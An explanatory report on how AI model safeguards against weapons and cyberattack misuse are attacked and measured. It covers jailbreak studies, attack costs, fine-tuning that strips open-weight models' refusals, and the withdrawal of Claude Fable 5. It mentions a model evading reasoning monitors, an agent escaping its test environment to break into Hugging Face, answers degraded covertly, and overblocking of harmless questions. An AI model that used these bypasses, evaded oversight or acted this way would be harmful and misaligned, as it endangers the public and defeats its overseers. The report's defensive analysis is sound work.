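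These findings weaken an argument OpenAI makes in the same system card. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort required rises steeply if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each exchange. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

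OpenAI had built several layers of defence, but its monitors were weaker on cyberattacks too. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, they caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity ones.

OpenAI reported a further improvement with GPT-6 Astra in September. In the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the earlier model. The choice of test can account for some of this kind of gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed collection of attacks was designed to get past earlier models, so those models were bound to look worse.

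The system card also reports better results against attackers that adapt over several turns, including some that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. The model passes that test only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed, which is a much harder standard than an average refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with five attempts would have a 36% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model alone, so an attacker would still have to get past the company's classifiers.

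Outside testers have seen a similar trend at Anthropic. When the security firm 0DIN tested three successive models, 130 jailbreaks worked against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. 0DIN already knew all 11 jailbreaks, so the count is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would fare against new ones.

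### FAR.AI's comparison

UK AISI does not name the models behind its published times, so customers cannot use those times to choose between companies. FAR.AI names the models it tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven closed models from four developers. The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

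The researchers tried the combinations on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each field had 72 requests. Half were technical questions chosen because the answers have little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, they first ran each combination on 8 requests per field, then on 24, and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

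An AI judge counted an attack as successful if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. When people independently labelled 600 answers, their labels showed that the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the reported one.

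The results for the newest model from each developer were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

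The two previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in the test.

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. An attacker with that tester's experience would need to try only a few combinations to find one that worked. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any one model, and they mostly worked in the same fields as the random ones.

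When the researchers asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one question, and Fable 5 for none.

Unlike UK AISI, FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less accurate, so some of the instructions the models produced may not work. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to newer research, this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable. They also doubt that it could explain such a large gap between developers.

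### Strong in biology, weak elsewhere

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though weaker overall, had no universal jailbreaks in biology, even among the combinations that the expert chose. SpaceXAI had closed that gap recently, since the expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

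The researchers also recorded how often each company's service blocked a plain harmful request before the model could answer. Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests and almost none in other fields. Grok's blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and few or none elsewhere. Anthropic's blocked every request in all five fields. So Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI were running filters outside the model, but used them mainly for biology.

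With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, OpenAI's service blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks at this stage, but at most a fifth of those about chemical weapons, nuclear material or explosives. The model still had no universal jailbreaks in those three fields, so its own refusals or a later check must have stopped the attacks. A developer evidently does not need an outer filter on every subject to pass a test like this one.

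### How FAR.AI calculates a price

The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the average cost per jailbreak, which is the cost of the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. The whole search therefore cost roughly $3,700. Both figures cover only the fees for using the model, and exclude the attacker's time, the cost of building the search tools, and any accounts the company bans.

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, not 63, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagine someone who takes combinations in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker tests that combination on about 100 requests in all, enough to be fairly sure that it is reliable. The expected cost is then

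price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

Suppose one combination in five passes the short test. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is a universal jailbreak, the search takes about 50 × 27 = 1,350 attempts, which cost $67.50 at 5 cents each. The researchers raise this estimate if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because near-copies give an attacker fewer separate chances to succeed.

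By this method, a first jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where no jailbreak was found for either model. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The cost can therefore change about tenfold with the attacker's method, but the models rank in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

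The order of the fields is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average cost of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the lowest of any field. But the estimated cost of a first jailbreak is $206 for cyberattacks, the highest of Grok's four weak fields. Many of the jailbreaks for cyberattacks may have been near-copies.

The researchers found no jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not calculate an average per jailbreak and used the rule of three instead. Under this rule, if N random tries all fail, the true success rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, the rate is probably below 0.3%, and an attacker should expect to try at least 333 combinations before finding one that works. FAR.AI estimates that such a search would cost at least $14,200.

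That figure reflects how far FAR.AI searched, not how strong Fable 5 is or what it would cost to break. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 floor in biology, although the test does not show that their safeguards there are as good as Anthropic's. The floor also applies only to someone who combines these 67 techniques at random.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned the test into a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no listed technique, or easily found combination of techniques, can reliably get useful help with attacks in the five fields. To reach the standard, FAR.AI recommends defences that some developers already use, including monitors that read the model's reasoning and internal activity, filters that take the whole conversation into account, and training that stops a user's instructions from overriding the developer's. It also advises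 companies to test combinations of techniques, because techniques that fail alone often work when combined.

Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a pass shows only that the model resists the listed attacks.

Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that learn from the model's replies. Timm and colleagues explain that each such attack needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models.

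Other testing suggests this omission matters a great deal. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked anymore. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the same two models, but it tested them with the kind of attack they resist best.

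### Do the gaps reflect priorities?

Comparisons between companies cannot easily show whether weak safeguards come from a lack of will or a lack of skill, because Anthropic and OpenAI may employ better security researchers. Comparing fields within one company is more informative. SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind each protected biology well but other fields poorly in the same model, in the same week of testing. Each company could draw on the same staff and budget for every field, so a general lack of talent or money cannot explain the difference.

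Biology may be easier to defend than other subjects, though. UK AISI suggests that companies can more easily block misuse in fields with few harmless uses. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI made a similar point about chemistry. The names of chemical weapons appear in international treaties, and the sensitive part is how to make them, which overlaps with ordinary industrial chemistry. Gleave also gave a historical reason, which is that companies' early voluntary commitments concentrated on biology, and safeguards take about a year of refinement before they are ready for a product.

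Tests found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models in any of the five fields, so defending against such attacks is feasible in chemistry and explosives. Both companies had been running layered safeguards since mid-2025. A competitor that started at the same time would also have had a year to refine its safeguards by July 2026.

Gleave's dealings with developers also suggest that priorities matter. When FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one company may reply that fixing it is "not on our roadmap", while another treats a similar finding as an emergency. This is one person's account, and he did not name the companies, but he describes their decisions directly instead of inferring them from test scores.

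The largest gap in the evidence is that FAR.AI did not measure how many harmless requests each model blocks. Anthropic's service stopped every harmful request before the model answered, but it has a wide safety margin and also flags harmless ones. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated the question as biology and passed it to an older model. A company may accept weaker safeguards to spare its customers this inconvenience, and that choice may have little to do with how much it spends on security.

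OpenAI's figures show that a developer can reduce excessive refusals of harmless requests with little loss of safety on dangerous ones. GPT-5.4 handled 69.6% of harmless biology requests without refusing too much, and GPT-5.6 Sol handled 98.9%. Over the same period, the share of safe responses to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. OpenAI tested the models without their monitors, so the figures don't measure how often the complete service blocks a biologist. They do suggest that better training can remove many false positives.

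Wide margins are much less practical in cybersecurity. Gleave points out that writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is similar to writing an ordinary part of an operating system. Coding assistants also bring in much of the developers' revenue, so a company that blocked every request resembling an attack would lose the customers who pay it most.

FAR.AI's data also suggest an easier improvement, which is to make models refuse openly harmful requests even when a jailbreak is added. Half of its requests stated a harmful aim, and without a jailbreak the models refused all of them. With a jailbreak, it was barely harder to get answers to these requests than to the technical ones. Gleave suggests that developers may see no point in defending against stated intent, since an attacker can rephrase the request, or may have overlooked an easy gain. He expects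 this weakness to matter more as conversations grow longer, because it is harder to hide a purpose over a whole project than in one question.

### Why Gleave became less pessimistic

Gleave worked on adversarial attacks for about a decade, and for most of that time he believed defenders would not solve the problem. He now thinks defenders with the right technology have the advantage in one important case: stopping a language model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many exchanges.

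His reason is that such an attack has to achieve much more than an attack on an image classifier, which only has to produce one wrong label. A jailbroken chatbot has to understand what the attacker wants and keep helping coherently for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. The understanding that makes the model useful to the attacker also gives the monitors something to detect. Gleave finds that even when his team jailbreaks a model, it is "really hard to get it to shut up" about its harmful plan in its written reasoning. If he could have only one safeguard, he would make the model reason in writing and have a monitor read the conversation.

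He estimates that a determined expert now needs weeks to break the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the 7 hours that UK AISI reported for 2025. The institute did find jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, but those were for cyberattacks, and it found them before launch, when OpenAI could still fix them. If a universal jailbreak takes weeks of expert work, most individuals could not develop one, but a government or a well-funded criminal group still could.

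Monitoring a model's written reasoning, the defence Gleave favours, may be getting less effective. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. A user who has jailbroken a model might be able to give it the same instruction, though OpenAI did not test this and found Astra harder to jailbreak overall than its predecessor. If future models reveal less in their written reasoning, monitors will have to rely more on the models' internal activity. Gleave cautions that several safeguards that use the same internal signals may all fail together.

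He remains pessimistic about dual-use requests. On The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the example of an OpenAI agent that escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed models would not help OpenAI's investigators look into the break-in, so they used an open-weight model instead.

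## Models that anyone can download and alter

No company controls what people do with an open-weight model, so criminals can switch to one as freely as OpenAI's investigators could. The only safeguards left in a downloaded model are those inside the weights, which the user can change. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which accompanies a set of programs for testing open-weight models, therefore describes many more ways to undo such a model's defences than to strengthen them.

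Attackers with the weights have other advantages. They can try as many attacks as they like without risking a ban, and they can see the numbers inside the network, as in the tests on image classifiers. One person can remove the safeguards and post the altered copy for others to use. If the developer later fixes a weakness, the fix reaches only people who choose to download the new version.

The size of the largest open-weight models makes them somewhat harder to misuse. They have about three trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most people would have to rent computers or use a hosting company. A hosting company could run its own filters and ban customers, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

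Models that anyone can download and alter are the strongest case for the view that misuse is inherently hard to prevent. The argument doesn't depend on assumptions about time-lock puzzles or continuous rewriters, because the attacker controls the whole machine. But a safeguard could still work if it were hard to remove or if the model had never learned the dangerous skill, and researchers have tried both approaches.

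### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

People usually adapt a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. In each step, the model processes a few texts and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. The same method can teach a model a company's house style or remove its refusals.

In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training against this. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack fails. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

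average over attacks a of [ H(a(θ)) ] + λ R(θ)

where a(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, H measures how much harmful skill it then has, R measures how much worse the original model has become at harmless tasks, and λ sets the balance between the two.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes two later evaluations, one of them by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in 2024, in which the method resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate to run. Other methods did no better, and fine-tuning consistently undid them within several hundred steps.

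One explanation is that fine-tuning, the training done after a model's main training phase, changes the model only superficially. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities and leaves those abilities in place. If a developer suppresses a skill this way, an attacker can restore it by removing the wrapper, without having to teach the skill again.

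Unlearning has the same weakness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning methods hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that a model will stay within safe limits, but they have not yet done so for any of the largest models.

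Designers have proposed dozens of defences, but progress is also hard to judge because each team has tended to choose its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford tried to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on all the data and others on data without most texts on dual-use biology.

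Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list, which another model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase.

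The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did about as well as guessing. They showed no apparent loss on subjects other than biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of biology text they had filtered out, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models still resisted substantially, whereas earlier methods had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a network's processing of harmful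 material.

But 10,000 steps is little training. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two leading chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good text to train on. The collection they used was a fairly harmless substitute for instructions on making a weapon, and making it and its tests cost more than $200,000. An expense like that would stop most individuals but not a government.

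The greater weakness is that a filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular scientific paper. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered them well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

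O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining many papers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field. A model without training in biology might therefore search badly too, but nobody seems to have tested this with large models.

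The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping the models would learn errors that were hard to correct. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with those subjects to guess better.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported removing hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model, after noticing that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks the model practised. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

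It then compared versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%.

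The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57 points the model would otherwise have gained over K3. The rest of the gain came from either ordinary training or security material that Moonshot's filter missed. The comparison does not show how much of the lost skill a user could restore by fine-tuning.

These figures are Moonshot's own, but UK AISI's tests confirm that the released model is good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one simulated company network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack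 cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest network. Nobody was defending the networks, so the results may not carry over to a well-protected company.

Moonshot's cuts were a weaker test of filtering than O'Brien's experiment, because they came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. But K3 was much worse at hacking. In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never used a flaw to run arbitrary code, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Most of K3.1 Pro's skill at exploiting flaws therefore probably came from the later training, including the part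 that Moonshot had filtered.

### Why biology may be easier to leave out

Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or compliant, so it can learn these tendencies from almost any text. A fact about a particular virus appears in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them is unlikely to learn it.

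Hacking depends partly on facts, such as the details of known flaws, but mostly on understanding what a program does. A model must learn this from ordinary code to write or repair software. It can also practise hacking, because a computer can immediately check whether an exploit works. In biology, checking often takes a laboratory experiment, so a model depends more on what people have written.

The commercial cost differs too. A developer can drop some virology papers from its training data and lose few customers. Moonshot could remove security exercises without losing much business, but not the general coding tasks that made the model useful.

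The evidence for biology is still limited. O'Brien's models were small, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, whereas a person trying to make a weapon would also need help with planning and failed experiments. A much stronger model might work out missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in. O'Brien and colleagues call for experiments with larger models to test how the filter's effect changes with model size.

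### A known jailbreak that still worked

Some open-weight models fail for a simpler reason, which is that their safeguards are easy to bypass. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made plainly. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak, none of which required much skill, on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of cases in every field, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

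One of the three was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on the new model without changes and took about 15 minutes to apply. The other two took 45 minutes and two and a half hours to develop. By comparison, UK AISI's expert needed more than seven hours to break a leading model's biology safeguards in 2025.

This result reflects a lack of effort by DeepSeek rather than the openness of the model's weights. Struppek and colleagues ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have used the same classifiers and monitoring as the developer of a closed model. It could also have trained the new model to resist a jailbreak that was already public.

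More work on safeguards would have done less for downloaded copies of DeepSeek's model than for the version the company hosts. DeepSeek cannot patch downloaded copies, and users who remove the refusals by fine-tuning don't need a jailbreak. Refusal training can still deter people who lack the skill or equipment to alter such a large model, at least until someone posts an altered copy. This deterrent was weak in the tests behind UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

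### How long a closed model's safeguards matter

Once an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability as a closed one, an attacker no longer needs to break the closed model's safeguards. How long those safeguards matter therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag as the number of days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 177.

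The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model in its index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, it found that the lag was broadly unchanged.

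Mythos 5 was the best closed model in June 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so anyone who could not get access to Mythos 5 in June could have had a comparable hacking tool about five months later. K3.1 Pro might also have been cheaper to run. When UK AISI compared slightly older models, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

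How much such a delay matters depends on the kind of harm. If a novice needs a fixed level of help to make a biological weapon, then once an open-weight model can provide that help, even perfect safeguards on closed models do little to prevent the attack. In cybersecurity, defenders keep repairing the flaws that last year's models could find, so the newest model is usually the most dangerous. Each new closed model therefore needs strong safeguards, even though they will matter for only a few months.

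Filtering could lengthen the delay for a particular subject, but only if nearly all developers of strong open-weight models do it. Moonshot found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks in its hacking test. An attacker deterred by Moonshot's filtering could have done slightly better by downloading DeepSeek's model. The lag in cybersecurity is also weak evidence of the lag in biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

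### Time to prepare

UK AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Companies and governments with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix flaws in their own software before an equally strong open-weight model appears. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

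This delay is a good argument for strong safeguards on closed models, since defenders have no head start if criminals can already jailbreak those models. But four to seven months is a short time for a hospital with old software and few engineers to prepare. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines or laws on DNA screening, can take years. UK AISI's estimates also imply that defenders must keep working, because the same period starts again with the next generation of models.

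Moonshot argues that capability should spread gradually. Maier reports that the company does not want open-weight models to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This principle restricts what Moonshot releases, but whenever competitors release a stronger closed model, it allows Moonshot to publish a stronger open one, whether or not defenders have caught up.

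Moonshot also says that open-weight models help defenders, for example by letting teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. The hospital consultant from the earlier example could run such a model privately, without sending confidential code to an AI company or being mistaken for a criminal. UK AISI adds that users can adapt an open-weight model to their own needs, and that the developer cannot change or withdraw it later. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what filtering does inside a network.

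Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of work with open models outside computer security. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to identify diseases in cassava leaves without an internet connection. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model along with its data and training code.

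Several of these examples involve small or specialised models that would be of little use for a cyberattack or a weapon. They are good reasons to oppose a general ban on open weights, but weaker reasons to publish the weights of every leading model. The case for publishing leading models' weights depends more on private use by defenders, research, and avoiding dependence on a few companies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who want these benefits must also invest in safeguards designed for open release, which it describes as still at an early stage. A developer that is unsure whether its safeguards are good enough can delay publishing the weights, which cannot be recalled once released.

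## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can switch it off after release. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, in response to a US government order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around safeguards that Anthropic called its strongest yet. Officials thought the company was careless with a dangerous product, while the company thought the government wanted more security than any developer could provide.

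### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The company described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

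In tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system), Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that handles Fable 5's blocked requests. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. In its launch system card, Anthropic attributed this to the classifiers, which recognised the cybersecurity tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. Only the safeguards kept the stronger hacking ability from the public, so a report of a bypass was bound to alarm officials.

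Anthropic trained the classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | block until Anthropic can limit access to vetted users |
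| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | allow |

The consultant's request for a list of flaws in a hospital's booking system would fall into one of the two middle categories, depending on how hard the flaws are to find. That line is awkward for a classifier to draw, because it may not be clear how hard a flaw is to find until the model has found it.

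The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. Users noticed it at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

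At launch, Anthropic also made the model give worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models, without telling them. After a day of complaints, the company began openly passing those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, but it also keeps honest users from knowing whether they can rely on an answer.

### Testing before launch

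The US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before release. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes one internal test, in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to get the model to carry out an offensive task and could go back to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

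A public bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for reporting weaknesses, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. Anthropic therefore knew when it released Fable 5 that narrow jailbreaks existed, and it expected more.

The company doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. This is good evidence that safeguards were a priority, but weaker evidence of their quality. Gleave estimates that safeguards take about a year to refine, so most of the protection must have come from earlier work.

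### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

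The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, and barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

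### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that, according to Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He found the refusal inconsistent for a company that says it puts safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and was "overly confident".

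Even by the Anthropic source's account, the government demanded a withdrawal hours before the written order, and the model stayed online until the evening. So Sacks is right that the company did not withdraw the model when first told to. It is much less clear whether the company refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although the company had also reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, even with every detail of the flaw.

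Anthropic could have paused the model while it investigated. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi thinks that it should have, even though he concludes that there was no jailbreak, only the line "fix this code". He argues that the White House needs the power to have such a model taken offline for a good reason, and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. A pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic far less than the 18 days of controls did, though the company could not have known that on Friday afternoon.

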